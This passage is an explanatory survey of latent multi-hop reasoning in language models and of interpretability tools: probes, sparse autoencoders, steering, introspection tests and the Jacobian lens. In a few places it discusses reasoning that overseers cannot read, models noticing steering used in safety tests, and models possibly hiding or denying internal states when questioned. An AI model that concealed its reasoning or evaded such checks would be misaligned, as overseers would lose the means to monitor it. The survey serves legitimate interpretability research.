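Early models were bad at reasoning without writing it out. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the "compositionality gap" that Press and colleagues set out in 2023, in which models often failed a two-hop question even when they could answer both of its parts. Even correct answers may not have come from reasoning through both hops. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Her name and "United States" may appear together so often in the training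 data that a model can answer without working out the year.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ruled out such shortcuts by inventing the facts. They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on statements about fictional people, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The models could state the individual facts and usually combine them in writing, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

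The order in which a model stores facts across its layers can't fully explain these failures. It could contribute, because a model that stores a marriage in layer 20 and the spouse's birthplace in layer 10 retrieves the spouse's name too late to look up where she was born. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order, and the models would have got at least half the questions right. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into its lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, and the model still failed.

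The same models could combine two invented facts that appeared together in one training document or in the prompt, and could also combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. The failure to combine two invented facts learned separately is therefore better evidence of how fine-tuning stores new facts than of a fixed limit on silent reasoning.

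The best evidence on real facts comes from *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026). It used questions whose parts rarely appear together and for which guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly. Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of the two-hop questions and 18% of the three-hop ones, rising to 60% and 34% with the numbers 1 to 300 as filler. Filler adds no depth, so the improvement must come from something else, perhaps more chances to retrieve each fact. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

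Gemini's figures are less certain because its written reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt used a prompt that discouraged written reasoning and marked any response that included it as wrong, but there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned in text he never received. *ImplicitHop* (2026) avoids this problem by testing open-weight models with reasoning turned off, and its results are similar. Models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions from memory, and at most 12% of those with four or more hops, although they could recall every fact involved.

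Another of Greenblatt's comparisons separates dependent steps from independent ones. Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time when asked to add two numbers it had to recall, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died. The model can look up both numbers in parallel because neither depends on the other. In a similar set of questions, it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum. That final lookup can't start until the addition is finished, and accuracy fell to 7.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%.

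Models do much better when the facts are in the prompt. In *ImplicitHop*, all three models got at least 94% right at up to three hops, even with 16 decoy chains in the text. At six hops, Kimi got 29% right and the other two were at chance. One plausible reason models do better with facts in the prompt is that attention can fetch them at many layers, whereas a fact in the weights may be available at only a few.

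Small models can't reliably combine two stated facts without writing out the steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion weights by giving them three people's birth years, saying that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asking for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. The largest standard models, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

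A leading model can combine two remembered facts without writing out its reasoning more often than not, three about a third of the time, and four almost never. It can go further in arithmetic, where GPT-5.5 handled five to seven nested operations almost perfectly. These figures probably underestimate the newest systems, because none is for GPT-6 Astra. They also don't measure how many layers one lookup takes. Models that fail to combine four facts may have too few layers, or they may never have learned to chain the lookups.

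### Feeding back an activation instead of a word

The argument that hard tasks force a model to write depends on tokens being the only way back to layer 1. Some architectures provide another way. In Coconut, a method from Meta, the model returns its own activation to the first layer without choosing a word. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, explains the procedure:

1. The model reads the question and computes the final-layer activation at the last position, as usual.
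2. Instead of converting that activation into a token, the program uses it directly as the input for the next position. This is possible because it has the same length as a token's starting vector.
3. The vector passes through all the layers and comes out as a new activation, which the program feeds back in the same way.
4. After a set number of rounds, the model goes back to producing tokens and writes its answer.

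In the example with 80 layers, ten rounds would allow about 80 dependent steps instead of eight, and a reader would see none of them. Coconut's developers also hoped the model could explore several possible next steps in parallel before choosing one, since a vector could in principle represent several at once, while a token commits the model to one continuation.

Recurrent-depth models, also called looped models, run the same block of layers repeatedly. Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, describe one called Huginn-3.5B. It starts from random numbers, which a block of layers updates using the question. The block then processes its own output repeatedly, for 32 passes by default, and a small decoder turns the final state into text. The number of passes can vary between runs, so the model's depth depends on that number as well as on how many layers it has.

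A loop doesn't necessarily make a model deeper than its rivals. Sheffield and colleagues point out that running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as a conventional model with 120. GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped model, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's previous models may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. That would be a large increase by recent standards, but small compared with the depth Coconut could add over hundreds of rounds.

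A new design's opacity can also depend on whether people can read its intermediate states. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, revises a stretch of text over many passes instead of writing it one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that the model's opaque depth is 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma 4 model if the state it carries from one pass to the next is unreadable, but only 1.1 times if that state is readable.

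### Whether the fed-back vectors do the reasoning

A model with room for more silent steps doesn't necessarily use them for reasoning. Du and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from Huginn's states whether the model's answer would be correct. It was almost perfect on simple maths word problems and fairly good on programming problems, scoring about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So the states contain information about whether the answer will be right. But this result doesn't show whether each repetition carries out a further step of reasoning, or whether the model relies on the patterns the classifier picked up.

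Kshirsagar tested whether a Coconut-style model that plays chess relies on the contents of its fed-back vectors. He trained a version of Qwen3-14B to explain its moves, replaced the written explanation section by section with the vectors, and then applied reinforcement learning, which raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61%. Play didn't change detectably when he replaced the vectors with random noise of the same size, or with a single fixed vector unrelated to the board. Play should have got worse if the model were using the vectors as a scratchpad. Removing them did slight damage. Setting them to zero did far more, leaving only 9% of moves legal after reinforcement learning and 1% before it. But the model may simply be unable to handle a vector of zeros, so this result isn't good evidence that the contents mattered.

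Kshirsagar concludes that training with the vectors improved the model's weights, and that the model wasn't using the vectors' contents when it played. The experiment supports this conclusion well for this model. It is weaker evidence about latent reasoning in general, because the model played legal moves more often but never chose better ones, and checking legality may not take a long chain of steps. He acknowledges that results from other settings are mixed. Repeating the experiment on a problem that demonstrably needs more steps than one pass allows would be much more informative.

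He also reports that two other groups found little or no benefit from reinforcement learning on models that reason in vectors. One group argued that the usual reinforcement learning method works by making useful intermediate words more likely, and these models produce no intermediate words.

### Able to reason silently, but writing anyway

Nearly all of these measurements come from tests that forced a model to answer at once. In ordinary use, a model can write out its reasoning first, and it may do so even when it doesn't need to. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) gave grade-school maths problems to a small Qwen model trained to reason in text. They told it not to reason, but it still wrote 575 tokens on average. They had to insert a sentence announcing that it had finished thinking to get a bare answer. Dhoot's models also tended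 to write out steps they could have done silently.

A silent score therefore shows what a model can do without text, but not how it reached a particular answer. GPT-5.5 can multiply four-digit numbers without writing any steps. If it does write out the steps, it may be relying on them, or it may have had the product before it started. Inserting a mistake into the steps, as Lanham and colleagues did, can help distinguish these cases. If the final answer changes to match the mistake, the model was using the text that time, even though it could have answered without it.

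## When a hidden concept is present, used or reportable

Inserting a mistake into a model's written steps can show whether the model was using them. Hidden concepts need a similar check, because finding a concept in the activations doesn't show that it affected the answer. It also doesn't show that the model could report the concept.

A concept is *present* if a suitable tool can decode it from an activation. It is *used* if changing it alters the model's behavior in the way we would expect from the concept's meaning. It is *reportable* if the model can name it when asked.

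A concept can be present in a model, used by it or reportable by it, and each of these can hold without the others. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) told Claude Opus 4.1 to think about aquariums while it wrote an unrelated sentence. The concept was present in the activations of some layers, but it faded to the baseline level by the final layer and had effectively no influence on what the model wrote. When Claude broke lines of text, it seemed to use a character count that was not in a form it could report at the time. And a model that has memorised how many legs a web-spinning animal has might answer "8" without the concept of a spider in its activations. If asked afterwards which animal it meant, it could still reply "a spider", because it can work that out from the question.

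### Finding a concept with a linear probe

Suppose an activation held only two numbers, and we recorded it while a model answered four questions about legs. Two questions describe a spider without naming it, and two describe an ant.

| The question describes | Activation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A spider | (3, 3) | 8 |
| A spider | (5, 1) | 8 |
| An ant | (0, −1) | 6 |
| An ant | (2, −3) | 6 |

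The average activation is (4, 2) for the spider questions and (1, −2) for the ant questions. Subtracting one from the other gives (3, 4), the direction that leads from "ant" to "spider". This difference of averages is the simplest kind of linear probe. To score a new activation $h$, subtract the midpoint between the two averages, $m = (2.5, 0)$, and take the inner product with the probe:

$$\text{score}(h) = (\mu_{\text{spider}} - \mu_{\text{ant}}) \cdot (h - m)$$

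If a fifth question gives the activation (4, 1), its score is 3 × 1.5 + 4 × 1 = 8.5, and a positive score means "spider".

Now suppose the model's later layers use only the second number, and answer 8 when it is positive and 6 when it is negative. The first number also separates the animals perfectly, since it is 3 or 5 for spiders and 0 or 2 for ants. A probe that used only the first number would always be right, but it would be reading information the model ignores. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2016 and 2019 researchers used probes to build a rich catalogue of information in models' activations. It warns that interpretability researchers still need to think carefully about what they can conclude from the presence of information.

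A linear probe can also miss a concept that the model does use. Suppose the activations for one concept are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those for another are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are (0, 0), so a linear probe based on the difference between them cannot tell the concepts apart. A model could still do so by multiplying the two numbers, which gives 1 for the first concept and −1 for the second. Whether a concept counts as present therefore depends on which decoders we allow.

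More flexible decoders have the opposite problem. They can learn the answers themselves, and even a linear probe can do this. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, a fitted linear probe can usually separate about 4,000 examples perfectly, however we label them. So its accuracy on those examples means very little, and researchers have to test it on new ones. The new examples should also differ in kind. If every spider question used to fit the probe mentioned webs, the probe may have learned to detect webs, and a question that mentions eight eyes instead would reveal this. A probe for evaluation awareness could likewise detect the style of test prompts instead of the model's recognition that it is being tested.

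Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn without help from the model's representations. They studied ELMo, an early language model, using probes that labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the labels are random, a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

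A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26 points. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network's 0.1-point gain in accuracy is poor evidence that it found more grammar in ELMo, since it learned the meaningless control task almost as well as the real one. Probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself.

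Control tasks also have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they remove the ambiguity of real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in ordinary text but always has the same label in a control task, so a probe does best by memorising the labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probes read a randomised model, so the score depends on the representations as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly the labels can be described using the activations. The description is short if the probe finds a simple pattern and long if it memorises. Control tasks are still useful for detecting probes that are too powerful, but selectivity isn't a clean measure of what the model represents.

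### Finding concepts without choosing them first

A probe can only look for a concept that somebody thought of in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns its own set of directions, called features, from a large collection of activations. In a simple version, it computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f$$

where $h$ is the activation and $f$ lists how active each feature is. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The second equation multiplies each feature's direction by its activity and adds up the results to rebuild the activation as $\hat{h}$. During training, the network tries to minimise

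$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and the second penalises feature activity, so the network learns to represent each activation with only a few features. For example, if it had one feature for each of the three overlapping colour arrows, only the red feature would be active when only red is present.

The features come without names, so researchers label each one by searching a large body of text for the passages where it is most active. A person or another model then guesses what those passages have in common. A feature that responds strongly to passages about spiders might stand for spiders, webs or things people fear. The label should therefore predict where the feature is active in new text, including text chosen to tell these possibilities apart.

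Barez and colleagues list several ways sparse autoencoders fail. Some features never activate, and some duplicate each other. A concept can split into several narrower features, or a specific feature can absorb part of a general one. For example, an "animal" feature may stay inactive on "spider" because a spider feature already covers it. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can also produce different features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that an autoencoder's coverage can have unpredictable gaps. A feature's label is therefore a hypothesis about what the model represents, and showing that the model uses the feature requires separate evidence.

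### Changing a concept to see what happens

To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers change the activation and watch how the model's behaviour changes. Besides steering and ablation, they can use *patching*, which copies part of an activation from one run into another. In the two-number example, the fifth question produced the activation (4, 1) and the answer 8. The table below shows what happens when each method is applied to one number at a time, with patches taken from the ant question that produced (0, −1).

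| Method | Change to the first number | Change to the second number |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, by subtracting the difference between the averages | (1, 1), answer 8 | (4, −3), answer 6 |
| Ablation, by substituting the average | (2.5, 1), answer 8 | (4, 0), no preference |
| Patching, by copying from the ant question | (0, 1), answer 8 | (4, −1), answer 6 |

Both numbers carry information about the animal, but only changes to the second affect the answer. Steering and patching test whether a change is enough to alter the behaviour, while ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the information. An ablation with no effect is inconclusive, because the model may hold another copy of the concept at a different position or recompute it in a later layer.

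Trying every intervention in a large model would take far too long. Attribution graphs narrow the search by tracing contributions backwards from an answer. Suppose the score for "8" exceeds the score for "6" by twice the second number. When the two numbers are (4, 1), the first contributes nothing to that gap and the second contributes 2. An attribution graph makes estimates like this for many features at many positions, and links each feature to the ones it affected.

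Feed-forward steps aren't simple weighted sums, so researchers replace them with a network built from sparse features. The graph describes this substitute, which only approximates the original model. A strong link in the graph is a prediction that researchers should test by changing the feature in the original model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used steering to test whether Claude Opus 4.6 plans its rhymes. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it ended the second with "rabbit". A readout from the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They edited the readout to describe a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. At a high enough strength, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the steering worked only about half the time. Some lines were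 odd, such as one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat".

Experiments like this may push the model into a state it would never reach by itself. In the two-number example, subtracting five times the difference between the averages turns (4, 1) into (−11, −19), far from any activation we recorded. Whatever the model does next is weak evidence about its normal behaviour. In *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025), 55% of Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent at the highest steering strength tested. Ablation can have the same problem if zero isn't a normal value. In Kshirsagar's chess experiment, vectors of zeros did severe damage, while random noise did none.

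Researchers can answer much of this objection by increasing the strength gradually, checking that the model can still do unrelated tasks, and comparing the effect with that of a random vector of the same length. Patching helps because it uses values that the model produced itself, but it can still combine them unnaturally. For example, the patched activation (4, −1) has a first number typical of spiders and a second typical of ants.

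Another objection is that steering may just make a word more likely without changing any concept behind it. A "mouse" direction that only promoted the word "mouse" would produce many of the same endings as a change of plan. The best control is to look for a change in an answer that doesn't contain the word. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" in the model's activations, the model answered "6". A push towards the word "ant" can't easily explain that, because the model had to use the fact of how many legs ants have. Their patching method can also be quite narrow, since it swaps an activation's readings along two word directions and leaves everything at right angles to them unchanged.

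### Asking a model about an injected thought

Lindsey tested whether a model can report a concept by adding a known one to its activations, so that he could check the model's answer. To make a vector for "bread", he took the activation from just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its activations, added the vector, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Requiring this order rules out cases where the model keeps writing about bread and infers from its own text that something is wrong.

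Claude Opus 4.1 reported a concept that Lindsey had put into its activations in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The released Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which makes a false-alarm rate above about 3% unlikely. Random vectors had to be larger than concept vectors to produce any reports, and even then the model noticed only 9 out of 100.

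Lindsey also checked whether injections simply made the model say yes. The same vectors didn't increase the rate of "yes" on unrelated questions where the normal answer was no. In another version, he told the model it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected word without claiming a detection. The success rate was still 18%.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used stricter checks on larger open-weight models. With an injection at one of the layers where Qwen3-235B detected injected thoughts well, the model also claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. At that layer, it still reported an injected thought in itself more often than it accepted these absurd claims. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to report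 an injected thought in a different model. A "yes" is therefore much weaker evidence that the model detected an injection than the absence of false alarms would suggest.

Noticing an injection is also much easier than naming the injected concept, and only naming makes a concept reportable by the definition above. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injected thought in up to 53.9% of coherent responses, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If the model had partial access to the injected concept, we would expect more of its wrong guesses to resemble it. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that detection and naming rely on largely separate mechanisms in Gemma 3 27B, with naming mostly in later layers.

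It also isn't clear what models detect in these experiments. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a condition in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were unaltered. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often reported this as an injected thought. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was an available answer, they couldn't reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an injected thought. Their reports could come from a general sensitivity to anything odd. The test didn't include Claude, so it leaves open how Opus 4.1 succeeded, but it shows that Lindsey's original design can't distinguish detecting an injected thought from this general sensitivity.

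Models can also fail to report something they have detected. Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusals from Gemma's activations, and its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They suggest that training models to deny having thoughts suppresses true reports as well as false ones. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model usually denied an injection even though its middle layers showed signs of detection. Giving it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms. So a model that answers "no" may have detected the concept and be denying it because of its training.

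Training can make models far more reliable at detecting injected concepts. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Rivera (2025) raised a small model's accuracy from 0.4% to 85%. Rivera and Africa then trained seven models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best one, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of the concepts. None of the trained models gave false positives on unaltered inputs.

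These models seem to have learned to recognise a particular kind of vector. Gemma 2 9B correctly ignored random noise 94% of the time, but it also missed nearly all vectors that pointed in a sufficiently different direction from those in its training. Researchers who use steering in safety tests therefore can't assume that the model won't notice, though detecting added vectors doesn't mean a model can report the concepts it forms in ordinary use. Detection also didn't help the models resist steering. Steering pushed the trained models into wrong answers to factual questions more often than the originals, by 4 to 25 percentage points, partly because the originals tended to become incoherent under strong steering, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer the vector steered them towards.

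### Why a later answer is weaker evidence

If safety testers ask a model afterwards what it had been thinking, it can see the whole conversation when it answers, so it could work out a plausible explanation without using anything it had computed earlier.

Singh and colleagues found this problem in other researchers' experiments, which seemed to show models reading their own activations. Those researchers had sorted sentences such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried" into two groups according to the model's activations. After seeing some labelled examples, the model could predict which group a new sentence belonged to. But in one version, a probe given only the words' starting vectors, before any layer had processed them, did as well as the model or better. In another, Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels used to define the groups, so that the groups no longer matched the sentences'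 meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have got by always choosing the more common group, so its earlier success could have come entirely from the text.

A later answer can depend on earlier activations. Lindsey made Opus 4.1 say an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. The model usually said the word was an accident. When he injected the concept of bread into the activations from before the forced word, it more often said it had meant the word. Injecting the concept later, during the follow-up question, had no similar effect. This suggests that the model compared the word with its earlier computations. But the model also made up a reason for thinking of bread, so an answer can draw partly on real internal states and still include a false explanation.

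The question can also change what the model represents, as it did with Claude's character count. For example, asking "Did you think this was a test?" introduces the idea of a test. Even a model that has access to the right answer may not give it. It may have learned to deny having thoughts, or it may be hiding something and have the same reason to hide it when asked.

An activation recorded while the model was working can't contain an idea that came from a later question. The tool that reads it may still be wrong, but the reading doesn't depend on the model answering honestly. Follow-up questions are more useful when researchers keep the conversation fixed and change only an earlier activation, as Lindsey did with "bread". If the answer changes to match the new activation, it must depend on that activation, not just on the text.

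### Tests for a claimed reading

Suppose a tool's output says that a model was thinking of a spider. Before accepting this, researchers should check the following:

1. The timing is right. The activation comes from before the model wrote "spider" or anyone asked about one. If the claim is that the thought was unverbalized, the word and its obvious equivalents must be missing from everything the model wrote.
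2. The reading adds something to the text. Someone who sees only the conversation, or a probe that sees only the starting vectors of its words, shouldn't be able to produce the same reading equally well.
3. The tool distinguishes cases. It should find spiders in new kinds of spider question and rarely find them elsewhere, and researchers should report how often it raises false alarms.
4. Another method agrees. A second tool is more convincing if it relies on different assumptions and training data, since two similar tools can make the same mistake.
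5. Changing the concept has the predicted effect. Replacing the spider with an ant should change the number of legs, while random changes of the same size shouldn't.

The first four are needed to claim that the concept was present, and the fifth to claim that the model used it. To show that the model could also report the concept, researchers would have to change the concept without changing the text and see whether the model's own account changed too.

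The fifth test is easiest to apply when a concept has one clear consequence, for example when the concept is an animal and the question is about its legs. It is harder to apply to a model's suspicion that it is being tested. The suspicion might make the model behave better, but the model might have behaved well anyway, in which case removing the suspicion would not change its behavior.

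## Reading hidden concepts as single words

The spider experiment passes the last of these tests, because changing the concept changed the answer to the number of legs that fits the new concept. To make that change, Gurnee and colleagues used a direction for "spider", which they found without the labelled spider questions a probe would require. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, uses the unembedding matrix, the part of every language model that turns the final activation into a score for each word. A lens applies that matrix to activations from earlier layers, turning each into a ranked list of words.

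### Three lenses

The *logit lens* is the most direct way to read a hidden concept as a word. It multiplies an activation from a middle layer by the unembedding matrix to get a list of words, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This is roughly right near the end of the network, since each layer only adds to the running vector and few additions remain. In earlier layers, the model represents concepts along directions that differ from the ones it uses for output, so the list turns into noise.

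The *tuned lens* tries to correct for this difference. For each layer, researchers fit a linear map and a constant that predict the model's final output from the activation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found that this lens predicted the next word better than the other methods tested at every depth. But a map fitted to predict the output can hide the steps that lead to it. If questions about spiders usually end in "8", the map will learn to turn "spider" into "8". In the first third of the network, all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant, which is the same for every input.

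The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, measures cause and effect instead. It estimates how a small change in an activation would alter what the model goes on to write. For each layer $\ell$, they compute

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the final activation at the same position or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th number of the final activation changes when the $j$-th number of the earlier one does. The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over positions $t$, over all positions $t'$ at or after $t$, and over 1,000 prompts that resemble the text models train on. The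 result is one matrix per layer, and the readout for an activation is

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

Multiplying by $J_\ell$ converts the activation into its average effect on the final layer. The norm step then rescales the result, as the model does before it chooses a word. The unembedding matrix $W_U$, written here with one row per token, gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers then read the few most probable words. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, gives the logit lens.

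On one prompt, the model had to identify Mars before it could name the colour red. The three lenses produced quite different readouts from the middle layers of the network. Depths are percentages, from 0 at the first layer to 100 at the last.

| Lens | What it listed |
|---|---|
| Logit | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below a depth of 58, then "Mars" and "red" |
| Tuned | "red" from a depth of 38 onwards |
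| Jacobian | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains how a fitted map differs from a derivative in one of the responses that Anthropic invited and published as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). If a model is representing basketball at one layer, a map fitted to the output predicts what it will represent by the last layer, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. A derivative describes the effect of a vanishingly small change, which doesn't set off that further processing, so it stays closer to what the activation already holds.

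Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt, each of which required a concept that was neither in the prompt nor the likely next word. The J-lens recovered the concept most reliably on all six, and the tuned lens came last. The J-lens beat the logit lens only modestly on two-hop questions, but by a wide margin on some others, such as rhymes and prompts in several languages. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next word, but that matters little for a tool meant to show the steps before the answer.

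### What the model could say and what it is about to say

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes how readily the model names a concept in general with how it is using the concept in that prompt. Averaging over prompts separates the two. Each number in the table below is invented and shows how much one extra unit of "spider" in an activation would raise a word's score.

| Context | Effect on "spider" | Effect on "8" |
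|---|---|---|
| A question about how many legs the animal has | +1 | +3 |
| A question about which animal spins webs | +4 | 0 |
| A story set in an attic | +1 | 0 |
| Average | +2 | +1 |

In the question about legs, the activation has its strongest effect on "8", the word the model is about to write. Averaged over many contexts, its strongest effect is on "spider", because few other contexts link a spider to the number 8, while many give the model a chance to name the animal. The J-lens therefore lists what an activation would make the model say across many contexts, which is a fair approximation of what the model could say given the chance.

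The J-lens also counts effects on later positions, which accounts for most of its measured advantage over the logit lens. Nanda points out that versions restricted to the current position did only mildly better than the logit lens in the tests of recovered concepts. His example of why later positions matter is "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Models retrieve facts about Jordan as soon as they process his surname, when "basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word but quite likely to appear later.

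It is still a little surprising that a hidden concept lies anywhere near the direction for its word. Nanda's best guess is that the many parts of a model that write and read a concept need to use the same direction for it. Any shared direction would work, but training keeps pushing them towards the one that helps the model output the word, and other influences tend to cancel out.

The method needs little data or compute. It outperformed the other two lenses with just ten prompts of 128 tokens, and researchers compute the matrices only once for each model. Reading an activation then takes one matrix multiplication per layer, followed by the model's usual output step.

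### The J-space

Each token in the vocabulary has a *J-lens vector*, its row in the matrix $W_U J_\ell$. A token scores highly when the activation has a large inner product with its vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a long enough mixture of J-lens vectors could reproduce almost any activation, and such a match would mean very little. Gurnee and colleagues allow only short mixtures, usually of at most 25 vectors, all with positive weights. The J-space is the set of activations that such mixtures can produce. To find an activation's J-space part, they look for the short mixture closest to it.

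They chose 25 J-lens vectors because, in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding more typically improved the fit no more than adding random directions did. The J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations (how much they differ from one case to another). Much of the rest seems to be information about grammar and other bookkeeping.

Readouts also make sense only in part of the network. In Sonnet 4.5 they were noise up to a depth of about 38 and mostly showed the next word after about 92. Gurnee and colleagues can't rule out that the early layers contain concepts that can be put into words, but in a form their lens misses.

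### Swapping one concept for another

A list of words is only a reading, and the model might make no use of what it names. To test for use, Gurnee and colleagues exchange one concept for another and leave the rest of the activation alone. They put the J-lens vectors for the two concepts side by side in a matrix $V$ and compute

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

The pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ gives the two coordinates, which are the amounts of each vector that together best fit the activation, and $\sigma$ swaps them. Suppose the coordinates are (4, 1), for 4 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant". Swapping them gives (1, 4), which removes 3 units of the spider vector from the activation and adds 3 units of the ant vector.

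Suppose, in three dimensions, that the spider vector is (1, 0, 0) and the ant vector is (0.6, 0.8, 0). An activation with 4 units of "spider", 1 unit of "ant", and 7 units of something unrelated along the third dimension is 4 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 7) = (4.6, 0.8, 7). Subtracting 3 spider vectors and adding 3 ant vectors gives (3.4, 3.2, 7), which leaves the unrelated 7 unchanged. The pseudoinverse is necessary because the two vectors overlap. The original activation's inner product with the ant vector is 3.4, which would greatly overstate the single unit of "ant" it contains.

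With the real vectors, making this kind of swap at every position in the prompt changed the answer from 8 legs to 6.

### Steps on the way to an answer

Some problems have several hidden steps, and the J-lens can show them in order. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, and it correctly answered 49. None of the numbers 21, 42 and 49 appeared in the readouts for roughly the first third of the network. The sum in parentheses, 21, then reached the top of the list at a depth of about 71. Its double, 42, followed about 8 points later, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. Patching experiments indicated that the model used these values at the same depths.

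Swaps can also change words other than the one swapped. Claude continued "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" was in the readout before Claude began the second line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". A push towards the word "light" doesn't explain why the word before it also changed. Another prompt asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small". The readout contained the English word "big", and swapping "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese character for "long".

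On 50 two-hop questions, the researchers replaced the unstated intermediate concept with a random one of the same kind. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Such a swap could also succeed if the vector for "spider" contains a bit of "8" and the vector for "ant" a bit of "6", so that the swap directly inserts the new answer. In that case, swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should take effect at the same depth. Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps of the intermediate concept, here the animal, worked about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model used the animal before it had computed the number.

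### How much the other 90% matters

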